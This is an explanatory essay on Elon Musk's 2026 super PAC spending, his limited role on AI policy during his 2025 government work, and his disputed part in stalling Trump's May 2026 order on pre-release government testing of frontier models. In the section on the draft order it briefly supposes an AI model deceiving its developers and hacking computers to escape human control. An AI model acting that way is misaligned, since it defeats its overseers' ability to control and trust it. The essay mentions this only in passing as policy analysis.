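The federal records behind this table stop on October 14. Filings in December added $40.9 million. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's total of $486 million, while *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026) repeats CNBC's total of $515 million. The totals seem to differ in scope. Mesa reports that Musk's federal giving was $445.6 million by October 14. Adding the December amount to that gives Bloomberg's total, and adding it to the Times' wider count gives CNBC's. America PAC also refunded $20 million to Musk after the election, which neither total appears to subtract. Musk's net disclosed spending was therefore between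 $466 million and $495 million, plus whatever he gave to groups that don't name their donors. Even the lower figure is about three times what the next-largest donors, Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, gave.

Close to half of the money went to the U.S. Senate race in Texas, where the Times estimated that Musk put $212 million behind Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. Most of it went indirectly. Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which passed the same amount to Texas PAC, a group that backed Paxton. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*, describe how the fund then came to dominate the state's broadcast advertising.

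Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. Governor Greg Abbott, who had received about $5 million from Musk, also lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took Senate seats from Republicans in at least six other states. The BBC counted 106 candidates backed by Musk, 44 of whom lost. Later in November, Musk told the DealBook Summit that he felt "pretty foolish" about having spent so much, but that the result might have been much worse without him. That is possible, since Trump and the war with Iran were both unpopular. But Trump had carried Texas by double digits two years earlier, so it's hard to argue that $212 million bought much there.

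### The super PACs that did fight over AI

In the same election, other donors set up super PACs specifically to influence AI law. The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Besides Andreessen and Horowitz, its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The rival network, Public First, started some months later and favors stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

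AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Musk put more than two and a half times that amount behind Paxton alone.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models and ran in a Democratic primary for the House. The accelerationist network Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the accelerationists spent mostly on safe seats. In the competitive race where they spent the most, they backed a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

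By October some of the donors were disillusioned. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These networks copied a method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. Such a group backs or opposes candidates based on their position on one issue. It supports members of both parties because it cares more about the issue than about who controls Congress. It enters primaries, where candidates agree on most other things and one issue can separate them, and it punishes someone as a warning to other politicians. Musk's disclosed money instead went to Republicans, mostly for general elections, and nobody lost his support over AI.

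The advertising in his races also focused on subjects other than AI. Andrew Romeo, America PAC's spokesman, told NBC News in September that its only priority was Republican control of Washington and stopping a return to "open borders, rampant crime, and woke policies". Musk's own posts accused Talarico of wanting to legalize immigrants to create a permanent Democratic majority. An ad's subject is weak evidence of a group's aims on its own, since a group will use whatever moves voters. Leading the Future, for example, attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, which had little to do with its reasons for opposing him. But Leading the Future says openly what it wants from Congress on AI, while America PAC has never asked for anything on the subject.

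Reports on the two networks' donors do not name Musk. Super PACs have to disclose their donors, and a gift from the world's richest man to either side would have been news, so he very probably gave nothing to them directly. He could still have helped either side through a nonprofit. The Times found that he made donations this cycle that the law doesn't require anyone to disclose, and the public doesn't know where that money went.

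Musk had ordinary reasons to stay away from both networks. One's donors included Brockman, whom he was suing, and the other's money came largely from people at Anthropic, a competitor. But he could have started his own, and a fifth of what he spent on the midterms would have matched Leading the Future's entire opening fund. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116.4 million to all causes in the cycle, by Mesa's figures, and the $50 million they gave Leading the Future was about 43 percent of that. As far as anyone can tell, none of Musk's political money in the cycle went to a group focused on AI.

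### What his candidates had done about AI

The candidates Musk backed don't have similar records on AI, which suggests he wasn't quietly favoring those who shared his views on it.

Of the candidates Musk backed, Paxton fits worst with the theory that Musk was buying deregulation. As attorney general, he investigated Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that children use. He was also responsible for enforcing Texas's AI law, which Abbott signed in June 2025. The law bans AI systems built to encourage self-harm, discriminate illegally or produce child sexual abuse material. It is milder than the Colorado law that xAI challenged in court, because it applies only where the developer intended the harm. Even so, Musk's two main candidates in Texas were the governor who signed a state AI law and the official charged with enforcing it, at a time when the tech right wanted Washington to override such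 laws. Neither man had a record on catastrophic risk, so they weren't obvious choices for an AI safety donor either.

The clearest test in Congress was the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from the budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Susan Collins of Maine, in whose race America PAC spent some of its first money, voted to remove it, as did Dan Sullivan of Alaska, whose opponent the PAC attacked in its ads. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, whose opponent it also attacked, had voted for the House version of the bill, which still contained the ban. Musk's money therefore helped politicians who voted on both sides, but their votes are weak evidence of what they thought about the ban, because the Senate was nearly unanimous and Hinson was voting on a huge tax and spending package in which AI took up a few paragraphs.

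Primary donations are more informative, since a donor who only wants a Republican majority can usually wait and support the nominee. Musk's best-known primary donation of the cycle was $10 million in January 2026 for Nate Morris, a businessman running for the Senate in Kentucky. Morris campaigned mainly against immigration and against Mitch McConnell, the senator he hoped to replace. He later dropped out for a job in Trump's administration.

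*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the industry money in each competitive race. For the Texas Senate seat, it lists $1.4 million from crypto groups and nothing from AI groups. Donors trying specifically to change AI policy, on either side, evidently saw little to gain in the race where Musk spent the most.

He also didn't back politicians who had asked for the kind of rules he once supported, including Bores and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who announced in October 2025 that he was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. Both are Democrats with whom Musk disagrees about nearly everything else, so his support would have been surprising. But unlike single-issue donors, he did not set those disagreements aside to support candidates for their position on AI.

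### What he got for it

Musk had strong reasons to keep Congress Republican whatever either party did about AI. He cares about immigration, spending and what he calls the "woke mind virus", and has talked about all of them far more often than about AI law. His companies depend on federal contracts and regulators. Democrats had also promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump if they won Congress, and Stanciuc reports that Trump said he would protect Musk if they did.

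The donations gave Musk access. After 2024 he got a government job and an office near the president, and Porter credits his spending with helping him get the job. By July 2026 he was again talking with Trump's team about how he could help, according to Isenstadt, and in October Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science. These events don't prove a bargain, and Trump also had reasons unrelated to campaigns to want SpaceX's owner on his side.

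Money on this scale can matter even when the candidates lose. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an expert on political spending who said it was also about "setting the agenda". If that is right, Musk could have made AI a Republican campaign issue in either direction, but he spent the money on border issues instead. His donations are therefore poor evidence either that an accelerationist bought the party or that someone worried about extinction was restraining it.

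Musk's donations may understate how much he cared about AI policy. Electing members of Congress is a slow way to influence it, and since he could telephone the president, he might reasonably have made his case in private instead. Donation records can't settle whether he did, because they list only his payments. His months in the government are a better test, since he had access to the president while the administration was rewriting AI policy.

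## What Musk did about AI while in government in 2025

Musk made some of the people most worried about AI hopeful about Trump's victory. On November 12, 2024, a week after the election, Tegmark appeared with Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson at the Web Summit in Lisbon. Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024) reported that Musk's growing influence was a main subject of their session. Tegmark thought Musk's influence could lead to more AI safety standards, according to Davies's *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (2024). That same week, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation started a petition asking Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI, and hoped for 10,000 signatures within a month (Crowley, *Musk to be Trump's AI advisor?*, 2024). The group's president, former congressman Brad Carson, later helped found Public First.

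This hope was reasonable because Musk had supported SB 1047 less than three months earlier, he was constantly at Trump's side, and Republicans could hardly dismiss him as a Democrat who liked regulation. His competitors also expected him to use his access, but to benefit xAI. In late November, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Musk would not be the White House's "AI czar" but would have "significant input" into who was, and that rivals feared he would favor his own companies. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a ‘dangerous combination’*, warned of the same conflict of interest.

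### Who got the AI jobs

Trump named Sacks AI and crypto czar in early December. Sacks had worked with Musk at PayPal and later invested in SpaceX, according to Axios' *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* (2024). At the time he looked less like an accelerationist than he does now, and someone who feared superintelligence could have thought him a decent choice. In 2023 he had called AGI "a potential successor species", and Fortune (2024) quoted another of his posts, about OpenAI's mission: "To the extent it might actually succeed, it's a reason for concern."

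According to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024), Krishnan's old firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter and then sent Krishnan there to represent it, and he spent time in the "war room" with Sacks and other friends of Musk. Michael Kratsios, the new director of the White House's science and technology office, had been chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel. In *The cast of tech characters who will be key*, Garfinkle (2025) called this "the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways" and noted that Marc Andreessen was reportedly helping to choose staff, but she also described Krishnan as a confidant of Musk's.

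Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded around the inauguration that signs of Musk's influence on AI were "conspicuously absent", since Trump was hiring people who dismissed AI safety. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two of the three main appointees, Sacks and Krishnan, were Musk's friends. He may have used his influence to help people he liked and trusted, without minding that they disagreed with him about extinction. Nobody seems to have reported that he asked for someone more cautious, or that he chose either friend himself.

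Musk did lobby Trump over other appointments, publicly urging him in November 2024 to make Howard Lutnick treasury secretary and calling the other leading candidate, Scott Bessent, a "business-as-usual choice". Trump picked Bessent and chose Lutnick to run the Commerce Department, which oversees the government's AI Safety Institute. Jared Isaacman, a billionaire astronaut and Musk ally, was in line to run NASA.

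Krishnan's appointment started a fight that Musk did join. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, and anonymous accounts on X attacked the choice, and some Trump supporters made openly racist comments about Krishnan's Indian background (Fortune, 2025). The argument moved on to H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Musk promised to "go to war on this issue", and Trump took his side. AI companies depend on those visas, so this was AI policy of a kind, but it concerned how fast companies could hire rather than the safety of their products.

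### Silence on policy, but not on AI

Transformer also observed that Musk did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election, a period of about two and a half months. This mostly remained true in the months that followed.

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, and Musk said nothing in public. Olson, in *Comment*, took his silence as a sign that he cared more about political capital and his business interests. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, although Olson described it as a list of requests that couldn't force companies to do anything. The rule closely resembled SB 1047, which Musk had endorsed the previous August and which used the same computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI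 released four weeks after the revocation, exceeded that threshold several times over, so the rule would have applied to it.

The next day, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on data centers. Within hours, Musk posted that the companies "don't actually have the money". Trump brushed the criticism off and said Musk hated one of the people in the deal. Olson's claim that Musk stayed quiet about Stargate is therefore not quite right, but Musk didn't give the warning Olson would have expected from the man who signed the pause letter, that such a rapid expansion might be dangerous.

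Over the next few months, Musk repeated his estimate of the extinction risk from AI to Joe Rogan and Ted Cruz. In February he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, saying it was time for the organization to become safety-focused again. In April, Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey posted "delete all IP law", and Musk replied, "I agree." That policy would help Musk's AI company, which trains its models on other people's writing. Musk did not ask the government to make AI safer in any of these remarks.

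In May, Musk tried to get his company xAI into a huge data center project in Abu Dhabi, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. When he learned that OpenAI would be part of the project, he told officials at G42, the Emirati company behind it, that Trump would not approve the deal unless it included xAI. White House officials reviewed the terms after he complained, then went ahead with OpenAI and without xAI. If the account is right, Musk was willing to use his position to influence an AI decision while he was still in government, and he did so to seek business for xAI.

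### The AI Safety Institute

DOGE's work was most relevant to AI safety at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had set up the institute to test advanced models, and AI companies voluntarily gave it access to theirs. On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to be fired and that this would gut the institute. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of about 3,400 NIST employees and described the institute as "effectively done for".

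The institute may not have been singled out. DOGE was targeting probationary employees in every agency, mostly recent hires with less protection against dismissal, and most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new (Axios, 2025). But the political climate was also unfavorable. In Paris a week earlier, Vice President Vance had said that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future of AI, and the institute's staff had not been invited to the summit where he spoke.

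Axios (2025) reported that NIST let 73 probationary employees go on March 3. That was about 15 percent of the number Fortune had given. None were technical staff, and 42 worked in the offices that handle subsidies for chip factories. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed the AI safety institute's survival to pressure from Congress, support from the technology industry and its employees' technical skills. It also reported that xAI had signed an agreement to work with the institute.

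The agreement is a point in Musk's favor, since the institute's work with companies was voluntary. It also gave him a stake in an office that his team had put at risk. Axios didn't list him among the reasons the institute survived, and if he had protected it, someone would probably have said so, because the story would have flattered him. There is also no evidence that he wanted to close it. DOGE cut so indiscriminately that its choice of targets is weak evidence of anyone's views. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, had been testing whether Anthropic's Claude would help someone build a bomb. In mid-February, for example, the government fired as many as 350 people there and then took back nearly all of them.

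Still, Musk could have protected the institute with one message to his staff in February. Lutnick kept it but in June renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name.

### Using AI to find rules to cut

DOGE also used AI to look for regulations to abolish. The Washington Post obtained a presentation dated July 1, 2025, on a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". The tool was supposed to review roughly 200,000 federal regulations, identify those the law no longer required, and help eliminate half of all federal mandates by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to the Post story as quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. Agencies had until September to finish their lists of rules to cut, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* puts the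 plan's projected savings at $1.5 trillion.

The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules, and an employee there told the Post that it sometimes misread the law and marked correct regulations as wrong. A White House spokesman said that nobody had approved any plan. Even without errors, the tool could only have produced a list of rules to repeal, because agencies normally have to publish a proposed repeal, take public comments and defend the result in court. In November, Scott Kupor, the former Andreessen Horowitz partner who ran the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

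Accelerationists would have liked the tool, but it is weak evidence that DOGE served their AI agenda. The federal government had very few binding rules on frontier models to begin with, and Trump had revoked the most important of them in January. Musk had also left before the date on the presentation. The project does suggest that his team was not particularly cautious, since it was comfortable letting an error-prone AI system help decide which laws Americans live under. This doesn't contradict Musk's own warnings, which had been about much more powerful systems.

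### Grok in the government

In April, more than 40 House Democrats complained about DOGE's use of AI in a letter to Trump's budget director (Rep. Beyer's office, 2025). The letter cited press reports that a DOGE staffer who also worked for SpaceX had built an assistant for his colleagues on xAI's Grok-2 model and hosted it on his personal website. It also cited reports that DOGE had fed sensitive Education Department records into an AI system and had used AI to analyze federal workers' emails listing what they had done the previous week. The Democrats asked whether anyone had trained Grok on government data and what kept Musk's staff from enriching themselves.

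The letter also mentioned GSAi, a chatbot DOGE used at the agency that manages federal contracts. It ran on models from Anthropic and Meta, two of xAI's competitors, so DOGE wasn't using AI only to promote Grok.

Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* made a more serious allegation in late May. One source said DOGE was using a customized Grok to analyze government data. Two others said DOGE staff had told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok, although the department hadn't approved it. A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product. Reuters could not establish which data had gone into the system, whether anyone had followed the instruction, or whether xAI would have been paid. The department cut off its employees' access to all commercial chatbots that same month, so the instruction may have had no practical effect.

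Federal law makes it a crime for officials, including temporary ones like Musk, to take part in government matters that affect their own finances. Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Reuters that Musk might have broken this law if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. If his staff had promoted Grok on their own to please him, that would have been unethical but not a violation. Nobody has shown publicly that Musk ordered the use of Grok.

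Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, responded with a letter urging the Pentagon to keep its AI contracts competitive, according to Reuters' *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*. The Pentagon's July contract offered xAI no more than its three main rivals got. In September, almost four months after Musk left government, xAI agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each, while OpenAI and Anthropic were charging a dollar. xAI may have gained a foothold while Musk was in government, but it didn't get better terms than its competitors, and Trump's most important AI deals that year went to Altman.

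### The break with Trump

Musk had said in April that he would spend less time on DOGE, and he left on May 30 after a friendly ceremony in the Oval Office. Within a week, he and Trump were fighting in public over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that the House had passed on May 22. Musk told CBS that it would increase the deficit and undermine DOGE's work. On June 3 he called it a "disgusting abomination", and he soon asked his followers to "KILL the BILL".

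Trump said that Musk was angry about losing subsidies for electric cars. Musk answered that the bill could keep those cuts as long as it also dropped the wasteful spending. Musk was also aggrieved that Trump had withdrawn Isaacman's nomination to NASA the day after the ceremony. The quarrel escalated on June 5, when Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk endorsed a call for Trump's impeachment and claimed that Trump appeared in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Neither man brought up AI policy.

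The tax bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked enforcement of any state law like SB 1047. Sacks called the ban the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Musk seems never to have taken a public position on it. A political consultant working with the ban's opponents told Obsolete, for *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, that people were trying to get him to weigh in. But the consultant thought Musk's falling-out with the administration had not helped, and that his support could hurt as well as help.

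The consultant had a point, since Republican senators who were nervous about crossing Trump might have been less willing to vote with Trump's newest enemy. But that can't be why Musk kept quiet about the ban, because he was already attacking the whole bill. On June 28 he wrote that the latest Senate draft, which still included a version of the ban, would destroy millions of jobs and do "immense strategic harm" to the country. He didn't mention the ban, and the Senate removed it three days later with no known help from him.

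The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, suggested in *The Senate Republican Budget Bill Adds Broadband Funding* that Musk stood to gain from the provision. The Senate had tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money, some of which might have gone to his satellite internet company. The think tank didn't show that this affected what he did, and it would be odd if it had, since he was trying to kill the bill that contained the money.

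The quarrel faded and flared up again through the summer. Musk called Trump on June 9 and said two days later that some of his own posts "went too far". In early July Trump said he would look into deporting Musk, and Musk announced the America Party. By August 6 Trump was calling him "a good person" who had had a bad moment. The two shook hands and talked on September 21 at the memorial for Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist murdered that month. On November 4 Trump again nominated Isaacman, Musk's choice to run NASA. Two weeks later Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince, and the next day he announced at an investment forum in Washington that xAI would build a large data center in Saudi Arabia. There is no sign that Musk asked for anything on AI safety as part of the reconciliation.

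### Why he did so little

Transformer wrote that Musk was probably just busy with other things, which fits his conduct well. He fought hard over visas, federal spending and the leadership of NASA, and he broke with Trump over the deficit. Transformer called the result "a stunning abdication of responsibility", because someone who believes there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction should think little else matters.

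Musk partly answered this charge in February 2026, when Patel asked him why he had bothered with DOGE if AI was about to make the economy grow so fast. Musk said that the United States would certainly go bankrupt without AI and robots, and that he had hoped to slow the bankruptcy down until they arrived. This explanation ties DOGE to AI, and anyone who believes it has a strong reason not to slow AI down. But Musk gave it eight months after leaving government, when DOGE's savings had fallen far short of his promises, so he may have come up with it afterward.

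Musk may also have had less power than people assumed. When Patel said that he'd had an enormous ability to enact reform, Musk answered, "Not that enormous," and later, "I'm not the president." He lost the arguments over the Treasury, Stargate and Abu Dhabi. But in December 2024, before he held any office, his posts on X helped sink a bipartisan spending bill in a single day, and he won the fight over visas about a week later. A lack of influence can explain why he failed to change a policy, but not why he didn't post even one objection to it.

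Another, more respectable explanation is that the law required him to stay out of AI policy. The White House said that Musk would excuse himself from matters that conflicted with his businesses, and rules for frontier models would have been an obvious example. But he never seems to have given this reason, and his reported call about Abu Dhabi would have been a strange exception. It also can't explain why he stayed out in June, when he was a private citizen again and the state-law ban was before the Senate.

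Commercial interest explains more of the record. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed a burden from xAI, and every specific AI measure that Musk or his team reportedly pushed for would have helped his company or hurt Altman's. But if commercial interest were his only motive, Musk should have supported the ban on state laws. Obsolete reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked the administration to override such laws, and doesn't list xAI among them. Musk helped neither side, perhaps because he didn't want to contradict his support for SB 1047 so soon, or perhaps because he had stopped paying attention.

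Musk may have changed his mind about governments. In 2017 he wanted a federal agency to protect people from AI companies. By February 2026 he was telling Patel that "maybe the biggest danger of AI and robotics going wrong is government", because a state could use them to suppress its people, and that corporations have better morals than governments. If he already believed this in 2025, he had a principled reason not to ask for a regulator. But some of DOGE's reported conduct was close to what he said he feared. Two sources told Reuters that DOGE staff had ordered workers to train an AI to detect messages from federal employees who weren't loyal to Trump's agenda. Reuters could not establish whether Grok was involved, and Musk may not have known about the project. Still, his time in government doesn't suggest that he was worried about what the state might do with AI.

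These explanations can all be partly true, and it's impossible to tell from his silence which mattered most. Silence is informative only when speaking up would have been easy and his earlier position gave people good reason to expect it. That was true in January, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and in June, when Congress was considering the state-law ban. On those two occasions, at least, Musk's fear of AI did not lead him to defend rules like the ones he had supported the summer before.

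Musk may have said more in private, but no known decision from his months in government was more cautious than Sacks and Krishnan wanted, which suggests he didn't persuade Trump. The most safety-minded federal policy of 2025 came in July, after Musk had left. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the renamed institute to test frontier models for national security risks and called for research into how AI systems work inside. Sacks and Krishnan got the credit for the plan. Musk was by then starting a political party to defeat Trump.

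## Musk and the White House in 2026, from the May order to the September accord

By the spring of 2026 Musk had made peace with Trump. Trump's officials were working on a way for the government to test powerful AI models before companies released them, an idea they had shown little interest in while Musk worked alongside them. Musk had wanted a federal agency to look inside AI companies since 2017. In May and again in September, Trump had to decide how much caution he would accept, and both times Musk could talk to him. These episodes are better evidence than Musk's silence in 2025, because this time other people close to Trump were already arguing for caution and Musk only had to join them.

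### What the May draft asked for

The scare began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

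The order officials drafted was much milder than licensing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full text. Several agencies would develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days, then release the model to "trusted partners" they had chosen together, so those partners could fix their software before attackers got a similar tool.

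The draft counted the 90 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as most news reports said, so the public might have waited longer. But no developer had to take part, and the draft ruled out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The tests covered only hacking. A model that deceived its developers or helped someone build a biological weapon would not have qualified unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The order would have done little directly about the catastrophes Musk usually describes, although an AI would probably need to hack computers to escape human control.

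xAI had already accepted the principle. On May 5, just over two weeks before the planned signing, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The draft would have brought in the intelligence agencies and set a longer period.

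The 90-day period was the draft's most obvious drawback. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the order but conceded that participating labs would release models later than labs that stayed out. They also cited the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and had used the full 90 days, the testers would have had about six models to examine at once, compared with two under a 30-day limit. xAI also had reason to care about the delay, since Grok 4's lead on a major index in 2025 lasted only about a month.

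### Who talked Trump out of signing

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) centers on Sacks and relies mainly on a senior White House official and two other people. Officials had briefed Sacks that week and thought he would support the order, but on Wednesday night he began to raise concerns. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody", as the official put it. One source mentioned opposition from other industry leaders, but the story doesn't name Musk. It also gives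 a more mundane reason for the delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were going to send lower-ranking executives because their chief executives couldn't come at such short notice.

Other outlets did name Musk. Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order by appealing to accelerationists at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But one of its sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation".

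The Washington Post's story, which another outlet republished as *Silicon override* (2026), is the most detailed and the hardest to interpret. Three people told the Post that tech leaders including Musk and Zuckerberg had warned Trump that the vetting system could hold back a technology central to the American economy. One of them said that Trump first decided to postpone the signing after talking with Sacks and other industry leaders. According to the same person, Trump spoke by phone on Thursday afternoon with several executives, including Musk and Zuckerberg, and then told his staff that the order was stuck.

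Musk replied on X, "This is false," adding that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP article published by Gulf News, reports that Meta made the same claim about Zuckerberg's call.

### What the anonymous accounts can establish

Nobody disputes that Musk and Trump talked, since Musk confirmed it himself. The disagreement is about when they talked and what Musk said.

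Musk has the better case on the timing. Axios puts his conversation before Trump's announcement, but the Post's source put it afterward, in a story that otherwise blamed Musk. Details that help the person being blamed are usually worth taking seriously. But the same source said Trump did not tell his staff the order was stuck until after the afternoon calls. Musk could therefore be right about the timing and still have helped turn a postponement into something more lasting. White House phone logs would show when the call took place, but not what he said.

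The evidence about what he said is weaker. Three people told the Post that he was among those who warned Trump. He denied knowing what was in the order, but he could have argued against vetting AI models without having read this particular plan. His denial is plausible, because Frazier and Rozenshtein list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft as the companies that the White House invited to the signing, but not xAI. However, Axios had published details of the order earlier that week.

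The four outlets' unnamed sources may be the same few officials, so their reports don't amount to four independent confirmations. People who work near a president can often find out that a call took place without knowing what anyone said. The officials who had spent weeks on the draft had just suffered an embarrassing defeat, and it suited them better to blame outside billionaires than their own boss. Musk had a motive too, since he is famous for warning about AI and would not want to be known for killing a safety measure.

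As other writers repeated the story, they also made it sound more certain than the original reporting justified. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an "overnight pressure campaign" by Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. It also attributes to Sacks the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted", which Axios had attributed to an unnamed source who referred to Sacks in the third person.

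Sacks's role is fairly well established, because the outlets agree on it and Politico had detailed accounts of his change of mind. Trump's reluctance is also well documented, both in his public remarks and by the sources. Those two causes would have been enough to stop the order, so Musk's opposition, if he voiced any, may have made no difference.

Whatever the truth about the call, no account, including Musk's own, has him asking Trump to sign the order. If he didn't know what was in it, he had not taken much interest in the most serious plan for testing frontier models that Trump's administration had produced. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were the most likely to be covered, had more to lose from the delay, but Kahn reports that both had said they favored the voluntary system.

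Sacks's objections to the order had some merit. He told Trump that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice, that it might delay even small updates, and that a later president could abuse it. Officials replied that companies could share a model for much less than 90 days, that minor updates wouldn't have to wait, and that the order wouldn't bind a future president anyway. They were right about the updates, but companies that depend on government goodwill can find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. In June, without any such order, the government used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that officials will demand access to powerful models in any case, and will do so through back channels if there is no settled process.

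### The version Trump signed in June

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, less than two weeks later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which does not mention Musk, credits Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that their models would only become more powerful and that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. After a meeting on June 1, which Sacks joined by phone, Trump decided that the industry would accept a 30-day period.

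*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Apart from cutting 90 days to 30, the final order barely changes the part on frontier models. The draft gave a consulting role to the head of the federal standards agency, while the final order gives it to the Commerce Secretary, acting through the agency head. This in effect gives Howard Lutnick a formal role in a process that the NSA and the Treasury dominate.

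Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with winning the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models, and with pushing for the clause against licensing. All of these except the shorter period were already in the May draft, though he may have won them in earlier rounds. His only visible gain from the canceled ceremony was to shorten the period by 60 days. This was less than the industry had asked for, since Politico's sources said it wanted the period cut to 14 days.

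CSIS took the result as proof that the accelerationists were still in charge, since most major developers, including xAI, had already agreed to government testing and the order mainly extended that arrangement to more agencies. WIRED called it a victory for Wiles. Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thought it gave officials too many ways to exert control. Both could be right, because a voluntary process can be a weak safeguard and still give the government leverage over companies.

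Outsiders can't easily tell whether xAI takes part. The framework that agencies built under the order was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The same group had petitioned him in 2024 to make Musk his AI adviser.

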